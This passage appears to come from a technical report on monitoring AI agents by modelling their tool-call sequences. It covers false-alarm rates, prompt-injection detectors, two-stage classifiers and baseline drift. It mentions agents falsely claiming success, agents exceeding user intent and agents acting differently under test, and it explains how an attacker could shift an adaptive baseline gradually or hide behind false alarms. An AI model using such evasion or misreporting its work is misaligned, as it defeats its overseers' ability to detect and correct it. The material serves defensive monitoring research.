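Even a very low false-positive rate per step adds up over a long session. If 0.1% of harmless steps raise an alarm, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 steps is

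1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

To keep the rate at 0.1% per session, the monitor could flag only about one harmless step in 100,000.

False alarms often come in clusters, which lowers the number of sessions affected. In 100,000 sessions of 100 steps each, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step produces about 10,000 false alarms. These would fall in about 9,500 sessions if they were independent, but in only 2,000 if they came five to a session.

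*Passing the Test You Trained On* measured this effect on agents. The researchers tested detectors for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a tool returns. On harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, a test environment for attacks on agents, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) gives these results:

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Harmless tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
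| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% |

The false alarm rate is higher per task than per output, by about as much as three independent checks per task would produce. The same detectors would have far more chances to stop an agent that called tools 100 times.

These detectors read text and do not model the order of actions, but the study suggests that any monitor should be tested on agent tasks, not just on ordinary text. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, so a test on those would have made it look safe to use. On tool outputs from τ-bench, another set of agent tasks, it flagged 66.9%. False-positive rates on one set of agent tasks predicted the detectors' ranking on the other fairly well, but rates on ordinary text did not.

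### Harmless steps that are new

Agents take new steps even when nobody has changed their model, tools or instructions. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, gives the chance that the next transition will be of a type missing from the log:

P(new) ≈ N₁/N,

where N is the number of transitions in the log and N₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once. To see why, remove one transition at random and ask whether the rest of the log contains another of its type. It doesn't if the removed transition was the only one, and this happens with probability N₁/N.

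Suppose a log has 1,000 transitions, and 12 types occur once. The chance that the next transition is new is then about 1.2%. Over a session of 40 steps, treated as independent, the chance of at least one new transition is

1 − 0.988⁴⁰ ≈ 38%.

A monitor that flagged every new transition would therefore flag more than a third of harmless sessions of this length.

Deleting rare transitions from the baseline causes more false alarms. If the operator removes the 12 transition types that occurred once, as Cho and colleagues do when they build their machine, each will look new the next time it appears in a harmless session.

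The estimate also works for whole sessions if each distinct path counts as a type. Since 82% of the SWE-agent sessions followed a path that no other session took, the next session has roughly an 82% chance of taking a new path.

### Unusual does not mean harmful

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why researchers had published so many anomaly detectors for computer networks while operators used so few. One of their answers was a semantic gap. A detector flags abnormal activity, but an operator needs to know whether that activity is an attack, which depends partly on the organisation's own rules.

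"Outside the Closed World" argues that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to known examples than at identifying something new as malicious. The "closed world" is the assumption that anything outside the examples of normal behaviour must be bad. This assumption fails when the examples cover only part of what normal users do.

Surprisal has the same gap, because it doesn't measure how common a step is in bad sessions. Suppose an agent emails a file immediately after reading it in 1% of harmless sessions, and checks a file twice in another 1%. If the two steps are equally unlikely given the states before them, they get the same surprisal. But suppose the immediate email occurs in half of bad sessions and the double check in only 1%. If one session in 1,000 is bad, a session with the email has a 4.8% chance of being bad, while a session with the double check has a 0.1% chance,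 the same as a session picked at random.

Naming the dangerous actions in advance only partly solves the problem. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested rules that require approval before actions such as sending an email, moving money or changing settings. The AgentDojo logs contained no approvals, so the rules fired whenever an agent took one of these actions. They fired on 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). On banking tasks, they fired on 97.4% of successful attacks but also on 79.2% of harmless runs, because moving money is a normal part of the work.

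### Comparing monitors at a realistic base rate

*StepShield* (2026) tested monitors on agents that act against their instructions, and calculated precision at the test set's base rate of 8.1%. A language model that judged the agent's behaviour had a precision of 60%, while StaticGuard, which looks for fixed patterns, had only 8.9%. *StepShield* describes this base rate as realistic, but many operators would hope for a much lower one.

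The odds formula shows what the published rates would mean if one session in 1,000 were bad:

| Monitor | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Ratio | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge (*StepShield*) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 17.0 | 1.7% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% | 8.0 | 0.8% |
| Approval rules, banking tasks | 97.4% | 79.2% | 1.2 | 0.1% |
| StaticGuard | 86% | 78% | 1.1 | 0.1% |

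The table shows that a monitor with a detection rate above 85% can have almost any precision. It doesn't rank the monitors, because they were tested on different tasks and different kinds of misbehaviour. Praetor, Dang's firewall for tool-call sequences, broke only 2 of 100 harmless tasks. At this base rate, fewer than 5% of the sessions it blocked would be attacks, even if it stopped every attack.

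### A detector that cleared no harmless trace

Zavrak cites Del Rosario's *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026), in which a model for detecting attacks in OpenTelemetry traces had a false-positive rate of 66.7%. Zavrak's comparison table lists the model as decision trees, but Del Rosario used a language model with eight billion parameters, further trained on security data. It was meant to recognise attacks whose steps look harmless individually, such as one agent querying a database, another compressing the data and a third uploading it.

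The main training set had 80,851 examples. Of these, 45,825 came from public datasets and 35,026 were artificial traces generated with another language model. Two short rounds of extra training added 141 examples. The final model correctly answered 74.3% of 70 multiple-choice security questions, compared with 42.9% for the original model.

Del Rosario then asked it to label 30 traces as benign, suspicious or malicious:

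| Traces | Labelled malicious | Labelled suspicious | Labelled benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 attacks | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 15 harmless | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The 66.7% false-alarm rate counts only the harmless traces labelled malicious. If "suspicious" also triggered an alarm, the rate would be 100%. With only 15 harmless traces, the 95% confidence interval for the 66.7% runs from 42% to 85%, but the model's labels showed no sign of separating harmless traces from malicious ones. Itclassified a routine report, in which an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed it, as "data exfiltration". Yet it labelled a trace in which an agent sent a password file to an attacker's website only "suspicious".

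Del Rosario attributes the false alarms to the training data, which contained so few harmless workflows that the model learned to treat any series of actions as a likely attack. A revised prompt stated that most business workflows are harmless and included two worked examples, one of them a database report labelled benign, but the results were exactly the same.

The explanation is plausible but untested, because Del Rosario proposed retraining on equal numbers of harmless and malicious traces but did not do it. The estimate that 90% of the training data concerned attacks looks too high, since almost a quarter of the set consists of general examples about helpful or accurate answers. However, those examples would not have taught the model what a harmless workflow looks like. The target for the retrained model was a false-positive rate of 30% to 50%, which would still be far too high for automatic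 blocking.

A Markov chain fitted to normal sessions can't acquire this bias, because its training data contain no attacks. But it also depends on how many kinds of harmless work those data cover. If the logs contain no database reports, the chain may flag the first one as suspicious too.

### Reducing the number of alarms

Separate baselines for different tasks prevent a monitor from flagging steps that are rare overall but normal for the current task. Suppose 2% of an agent's sessions are refund tasks. The agent issues a refund after 40% of its file reads in those sessions and never issues one in other sessions. If all sessions contain about the same number of reads, a single baseline gives the step from reading to refunding a probability of 0.8%, or a surprisal of 7.0 bits. A baseline for refund tasks gives it a probability of 40%, or 1.3 bits.

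Using a separate baseline for each task leaves less data for each one. If 2% of sessions are refunds, a log of 1,000 sessions would contain only 20 for the refund baseline. False alarms can also return if the monitor misclassifies the task. Dhodapkar and Pishori point out that their monitor would raise more of them if it misclassified system administration as communication work.

An operator can keep long sessions from causing more false alarms than short ones by calibrating the threshold on whole held-out sessions, which sets the alarm rate per session instead of per step. The threshold for each step then has to be stricter, so a single moderately unusual step in a long session may no longer raise an alarm. If the monitor scores a session only after it ends, the alarm also comes too late to prevent harm. Changing only the unit in which the rate is reported doesn't change the number of false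 alarms, since 0.1% per step and 9.5% per session can describe the same monitor.

Grouping repeated alarms saves work when many have the same cause, as in the long runs of false alarms from Ju and Vardi's detector. If 300 sessions in one night contain the same new transition, a reviewer can examine a few and close the whole group. But if one of the 300 is an attack, a reviewer who opens five at random has only a 1.7% chance of finding it. An attacker could also cause harmless alarms first to provide cover. Axelsson mentions old advice to burglars to defeat an alarm during working hours, when staff are used to false ones.

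Repeated alarms can also be useful evidence if their causes are independent. If each alarm multiplies the odds of misuse by 8, one alarm about an account raises them from 1:999 to 8:999, a second to 64:999 and a third to 512:999, or a 34% chance. Several alarms about the same unusual but harmless customer are not independent, so they should count for much less. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course between acting on every signal and ignoring them all, but an attacker may finish before the next alarm.

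### Passing alarms to a slower reviewer

A monitor that needs little computing power can send flagged sessions to a language model or a person for review. Suppose the language-model judge from *StepShield* reviewed the 11,883 sessions that SafetyDrift would flag in the earlier example, with its error rates unchanged. It would confirm about 90 of the 95 real violations but also wrongly confirm about 660 of the 11,788 false alarms, raising precision from 0.8% to 12%. The true figure would probably be lower, because harmless sessions that one monitor wrongly flags are more likely to be wrongly flagged by another. At about four seconds per judgement, a typical time reported in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), the reviews would take 13 hours if they ran one after another.

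Anthropic uses a similar arrangement in its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent used to ask for permission before running commands or changing files, and that users had to approve so many requests that they stopped paying close attention. Now a fast classifier checks actions and passes suspicious ones to a slower classifier. According to a summary by gu-log (2026), the fast stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real tool calls, and the two stages together flagged 0.4%.

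That is a large improvement, but the rate is per action. If errors were independent, a session of 100 actions would still have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. The second stage can also clear an action that the first was right to flag, and it doesn't check actions that the first stage missed. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* reports that the full system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 9% to 30%.

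Human reviewers are not necessarily more reliable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports company research suggesting that automatic checks lead to fewer harmful actions than manual approval. The research relied partly on sessions that Anthropic's own safety system had flagged and a model had graded, so the finding needs independent confirmation.

### Matching the threshold to the staff

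An operator can also set the number of alarms to match what people have time to review. If reviewers can read 200 of 100,000 sessions, the monitor sends them the 200 with the highest scores. If 100 of the 100,000 sessions are bad, at least half of the alarms will be false, even if all 100 bad sessions are among the 200.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested this approach on false successes, which are runs where an agent claims to have finished a task but hasn't. Its detector used the words in each run. Flagging the highest-scoring 5% of runs caught 51% of the false successes. Flagging 10% caught 72%, and half of the flagged runs were false successes. These figures imply that about 7% of all runs were false successes. If only one run in 1,000 were a false success, at most 1% of the runs flagged at the 10% level would be false successes.

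A fixed quota keeps the workload steady but makes the number of missed violations depend on how busy the system is. If traffic doubles but the number of reviewers doesn't, the threshold rises and some sessions that would have been reviewed no longer are. On a day with no violations, reviewers still receive 200 false alarms. The operator also has to either wait until the end of the day to know which scores are highest or use a threshold from earlier days, which lets the number of alarms vary.

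## What happens when normal behaviour changes?

When an agent's normal behaviour changes, its baseline still describes the old behaviour, so harmless sessions begin to look unlikely. The false-positive rate also moves away from the one the operator chose, because new sessions are no longer exchangeable with the held-out sessions used to set the threshold. Statisticians call a change in transition probabilities over time nonstationarity. A simple test can detect it but can't identify the cause, and a baseline that updates itself may come to treat harmful behaviour as normal.

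### Four sources of change

| Source | Example from the support agent |
|---|---|
| Phases within a session | It mostly searches at the start and mostly writes near the end |
| Mix of tasks | Refund requests rise from 2% to 20% of sessions |
| The agent itself | The operator edits the prompt or adds a tool, or the provider updates the model |
| Users and environment | Customers ask longer questions, or the database starts returning errors |

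Phases recur in every session, so even a recent log mixes them. A new mix of tasks can change the transition matrix even if the agent handles each task as before. An update to the agent usually affects every session at once, while users tend to change their habits gradually.

The monitor's labels can hide a change in behaviour. Dar's monitoring system, Taxi, sorts new steps into a list of behaviours that stays fixed until someone publishes a new version. When Taxi sorts by embedding, it puts each step in the nearest group, so even a new kind of step gets an old label. When it sorts by text pattern, it leaves a step that fits no pattern unlabelled, and a rise in unlabelled steps can be a sign that the list is out of date.

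### Why a mixture of two chains is not a chain

Suppose an agent has only two actions, *read* and *write*, and does two kinds of task equally often. It repeats its last action 90% of the time in one kind and switches 90% of the time in the other. Each kind of task follows a first-order chain, but a matrix fitted to all the sessions gives every transition a probability of 0.5.

Now suppose the agent has just read twice in a row. The session is then 90% likely to be the repeating kind, so the probability of a third read is

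0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If the agent wrote and then read, the session is 90% likely to be the switching kind, and the probability that it reads again is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The current state is *read* in both cases, but the probability of the next step also depends on the state before it. The mixture is therefore not a Markov chain, even though each task is. It would still be one if the current state revealed the task, for instance because the two tasks shared no tools.

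The mix of tasks can also change while each task stays the same. If the repeating task grows from 50% to 80% of sessions, the pooled probability of a repeat rises from 0.5 to 0.74.

### Testing for a change

An operator can test for a change by comparing the baseline's counts with those from a later window. For the support agent's *read* row, the counts might be:

| Next state after *read* | search | read | write | end | Total |
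|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 40 | 140 | 40 | 240 |
| Later window | 10 | 20 | 50 | 40 | 120 |
| Expected in the window if nothing changed | 10 | 20 | 63.3 | 26.7 | 120 |

The expected counts come from pooling the two periods. Of the 360 reads, 190 led to a draft, so 120 reads should lead to about 63.3. The chi-squared statistic works as it did in the test of a chain's order, but here it adds up the gaps in both periods. The *search* and *read* columns match their expected counts exactly, which leaves the *write* and *end* columns:

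1.40 + 2.81 + 3.33 + 6.67 = 14.2.

Four possible next states give 3 degrees of freedom, so the statistic would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time if nothing had changed. The row has therefore probably changed. Sessions now end immediately after 33% of reads, up from 17%.

The test can't show why the agent's behaviour changed. The agent may have a new prompt with instructions not to answer certain questions, the drafting tool may be failing, or more customers may be sending duplicate requests. Someone may also be using the agent to open files and collect their contents.

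A small window can miss the same change. With 24 reads in the same proportions, from about 20 sessions, the statistic would be only 4.4. Testing all five rows at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm about 23% of the time. Testing each row at the 1% level instead raises the limit for the *read* row to 11.3, but the earlier statistic of 14.2 still exceeds it.

The chi-squared limit assumes independent transitions, but one unusual customer can account for many reads in a single session. To allow for this, the operator can shuffle the labels "baseline" and "window" among whole sessions, recalculate the statistic a few thousand times and count how often it reaches 14.2. The calibration should copy the live test closely. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, simulated a monitor that looks for drift in agents' written reasoning. When they set its limit by splitting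 the baseline sample in half, a common shortcut, it raised warnings on about 90% of the high-risk agents that hadn't changed. A mismatch in sample size caused these false warnings, and resampling in the same way as the live test removed the mismatch.

Earlier work on system calls used a similar test to find phases within one run of a program. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *High Order Non-Stationary Markov Models and Anomaly Propagation Analysis in Intrusion Detection* (2007) describes a method that slides a window along the trace. At each position, it fits one transition matrix to the left half of the window and another to the right half, then uses a chi-squared test to compare both with the matrix for the whole window. A significant difference marks a possible change of phase. The method then fits a separate Markov chain to each phase.

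The demonstration used a trace of 40,000 calls from Internet Explorer, which first browsed websites and then downloaded large files. The test rejected the hypothesis of no change at only one point, around call 15,000. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single trace, and a 5% test repeated at many points can reject the hypothesis at one of them by chance.

At run time, the monitor uses the current phase's chain until that chain predicts badly, then switches to whichever chain fits best. A minimum number of calls between switches stops it from changing back and forth. Because the monitor can switch chains, an attack during browsing could go undetected if it resembled a download. A short agent session of, say, ten steps has too few transitions to locate a change of phase, so an operator would have to learn the phases from many sessions together.

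### What stays the same across models

Cho and colleagues used logs from four language models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) doing the same customer-service tasks from tau2-bench. They measured replay fitness, the share of a session's steps that their finite-state machine can follow before it reaches a transition it lacks. A single machine built from all four models' logs had a fitness of 1.000 on each model.

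That result is less surprising because the machine had learned from every model it was tested on. In a harder test, where the machine was built from one model and tested on another, average fitness was 0.962 for the airline agent, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecoms. Even these high averages could mean a noticeable number of alarms. If the first missing transition came halfway through a session on average, a fitness of 0.962 would mean that about 8% of sessions contained one.

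Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the permitted transitions more than the language model does, and that the models differ only in their transition probabilities. That difference is important for a Markov chain. The support agent's *read* row shows how probabilities can change while the permitted transitions stay the same. The same four next states appear in both periods, so a list of permitted transitions would show no change, but the chi-squared test finds a clear one. The permitted transitions, which carry over between models, may also be less useful for detection, since replay fitness alone predicted failed runs no better than chance.

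Failure was harder to predict when the model changed. Cho and colleagues' failure classifier had a mean AUROC of 0.877 when they trained and tested it on the same model, but 0.786 when they tested it on a different one. The drop was largest for the airline agent, from 0.926 to 0.773, and the worst pair of models on retail tasks scored only 0.54, close to chance.

Dar found clear differences in the transitions themselves. Four agents reviewed the same possible security flaws with the same tools and the same limit of 20 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 tended to consult a tool for known vulnerability patterns just before reaching a verdict. The two Gemini models rarely did this. Gemini 2.5 Pro often followed one attempt to recover from an error with another. After a failed call, it adjusted the same call 62% of the time, while DeepSeek R1 switched to a different tool 60% of the time.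 A baseline fitted to one of these agents would therefore assign low probability to some of another's ordinary transitions.

The task still mattered more than the model. Dar compared how often each behaviour appeared in a run, using a similarity score where 1 means identical profiles. Two models working on the same flaw scored 0.58 on average, and one model working on two different flaws scored 0.29. A shift in the mix of tasks could therefore disturb a baseline more than a change of model. However, the comparison ignores the order of behaviours, so it doesn't measure how far the transition probabilities differ.

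The close match that Dhodapkar and Pishori found between two Claude models adds little, because they had only 19 sessions with the second one.

### Changes behind a fixed model name

An operator who edits a prompt or chooses a new model knows when to expect a change in the agent's behaviour. But a provider can also change a hosted model, or the system that serves it, without changing the model's name. Some published cases of this have stronger evidence than others.

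The best-supported case comes from Anthropic's own report, cited in *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), on three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. One bug misrouted up to 16% of requests, and another inserted stray characters into the output. Developers had no new version name to alert them. These were faults in the serving system, but their effects could appear in an agent's logs just as those of a new model would.

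Chishti and colleagues also cite a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou as a case of a model changing without a new version. The share of GPT-4's code that ran exactly as returned fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, describes the same study as a comparison of the March and June versions, which would make it good evidence that versions differ but weaker evidence of change without a new version. Kaplan also reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a model name that the provider can redirect to updated versions. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, but their study doesn't state how small a difference its method could reliably measure.

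*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) makes the most striking claim because it concerns a dated version of GPT-4o, which developers would expect to stay fixed. GPT-4o judged the work of an agent that adapted to its verdicts, and Liu measured how far the preferences learned on one type of task carried over to another. The average score was 1.18 in May 2026 and exactly zero in all eight runs in June. Liu attributes the drop to an unannounced update. But the requests went through a third-party service, and a later run through a different service gave 0.99, close to the May result. A fault in the first service would explain both the zeros and the later score.

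Chishti and colleagues' own test is also weak evidence. A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one check the next, but they ran the prompts by hand through a web interface, and repeated runs of the same prompt could differ anyway.

These studies show that silent changes are a realistic risk, but none of them measured transitions between tool calls, so they don't show how often such a change would disturb a Markov baseline. An operator can make later diagnosis easier by logging the model's name, the date, the prompt and the list of tools with every session.

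### Ways to update the baseline

The cleanest response to a known change is a separate baseline for each version of the agent. Its drawback is the cold start. The support agent's baseline took 200 sessions to collect, and until the new version has run that many, its estimates will be poor. The operator can shorten the wait by treating the old matrix as a limited amount of data. If the old *read* row counts as 60 reads, ten of which ended the session, then after the 120 reads in the later window the new estimate is

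(40 + 10) / (120 + 60) ≈ 28%.

An estimate that combines the old and new data lies between the old rate of 17% and the new rate of 33%, and the old data matter less as new sessions arrive. Cho and colleagues' results suggest another shortcut, which is to keep the old list of permitted transitions and re-estimate only the probabilities.

For gradual change, the operator can let old sessions fade. After each session, the monitor multiplies every count by a factor such as 0.99 and then adds the new transitions. The total weight settles at

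1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 sessions' worth.

A session's weight in the baseline halves after 69 more sessions. After 100 sessions of new behaviour, that behaviour makes up 63% of the baseline.

Forgetting also makes the baseline less certain. The support agent reads 1.2 files per session, so its *read* row would hold about 120 reads' worth of data instead of 240. With add-one smoothing, an email straight after a read would have a probability of 1/125 and a surprisal of 7.0 bits, down from 7.9, although the agent has still never taken that step. A legitimate transition that occurs once in 500 sessions will also have almost no weight left by the time it occurs again.

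Researchers studying users' typed commands faced the same problem. In *Approaches to Online Learning and Concept Drift for User Identification in Computer Security* (1998), Lane and Brodley measured the direction and size of the change in a user's behaviour to decide how to update the user's profile. Ju and Vardi updated each profile once, halfway through their test.

A separate matrix for each phase or task suits behaviour that alternates between known patterns. Dhodapkar and Pishori use one for each task category. If the share of refund requests rises, the refund matrix stays the same and the monitor uses it more often. The method doesn't help when the agent starts handling refunds differently.

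The strictest response, which Narayanan and Nagaraj propose for financial institutions, is to suspend the agent until someone has tested it again. An agent can run only while it has validated status, which it can lose automatically if its reasoning drifts, if another agent it depends on fails, or if the provider reports a new version of the underlying model. To regain that status, a high-risk agent must pass security tests and supply at least 500 samples of its reasoning for a new baseline. In a simulation with 17 agents, one failure suspended exactly the six agents that depended on the failed one, directly or indirectly. The simulation shows that the rule works as designed, but not how much harm the lost service would cause. A version check would also miss any change that the provider doesn't announce.

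### Adapting without learning the harm

A fixed baseline becomes outdated as normal behaviour changes, but an adaptive one can learn to treat a harmful change as normal, as can a baseline trained on logs that contain leaks. If a hijacked support agent starts leaking a file by email immediately after a read in one session out of 20, the surprisal of that step falls from 7.0 bits to 4.4 under an adaptive baseline with a forgetting factor of 0.99.

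Leaving flagged sessions out of the update keeps the leak out of the baseline for as long as the monitor flags it. But if the operator introduces a legitimate feature that emails a file as soon as the agent has read it, the monitor will flag the feature indefinitely, because those sessions never enter the baseline.

A patient attacker can avoid the alarm by shifting the baseline gradually. They could begin with one extra read per session and add more as the baseline adjusts, so that no single session needs to look unusual. In session D, the agent reads twenty files in a row. Under the original matrix, each of the 19 repeated reads adds 2.6 bits, for a total of 49 bits. Once the probability of a repeated read has risen from 17% to 60%, the same 19 repeats add only 14 bits.

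A fixed set of reference tasks helps narrow down the cause of a change. The agent repeats these tasks at regular intervals in a test environment, with the same files and simulated users each time. If the *read* row changes in live sessions but not on the reference tasks, the likely cause is the users, the mix of tasks or the live environment. If it changes in both, the agent has probably changed.

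Kaplan's method for measuring changes in language models' behaviour suggests how to interpret such a test. It begins with a null test, which compares two samples from one unchanged model to measure how much they differ by chance. The method is then applied to models with deliberate changes of known strength, to see which changes it can detect. A report of no difference includes how large a change could have gone unnoticed.

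Kaplan's experiments also show the risk of relying on a single setting or a single score. A model trained on medical advice, up to three-quarters of it harmful, behaved much like one trained only on correct advice when it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. An operator who shortens an agent's reasoning to save money should therefore repeat the reference tasks at the new setting. A score averaged over many kinds of behaviour missed changes concentrated in a few, which is a reason to test each row of the matrix separately. The experiments used two small models and chat-format questions, so they don't establish how large these effects would be for tool calls.

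A reference set covers only the tasks someone chose to include. It would not reveal an attacker who changes what happens in live sessions, and an agent may behave differently if it can tell a test from real work.

Human approval addresses the risk that an attack becomes part of the baseline. The monitor can estimate a new matrix continuously, while a person decides whether it replaces the old one. For the support agent, the reviewer would look at the sessions that ended straight after a read, since that transition changed most. Chishti and colleagues propose a similar check for new versions of a model. Developers set minimum standards for each area of risk, and an update that fails any of them waits for review. This can stop a bad update only if the provider still offers the old version. If the provider changes the model without notice, the tests can only detect the change afterwards.

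Reviewers may also become used to approving changes. In Dar's data, most of the runs that were least likely under an agent's own transition probabilities ended in a correct verdict, so reviewers who read such runs will mostly find harmless behaviour.

Gradual change can also pass review. If the share of reads followed by another read rises by three percentage points a month, comparing two consecutive months of 120 reads each gives a chi-squared statistic of about 0.4, far below the limit of 3.8. Yet over a year the share rises from 17% to 53%. The operator can catch this by comparing each proposed baseline with the original as well as the latest approved one. The reviewer then has to account for the whole difference since the start, including every legitimate change.
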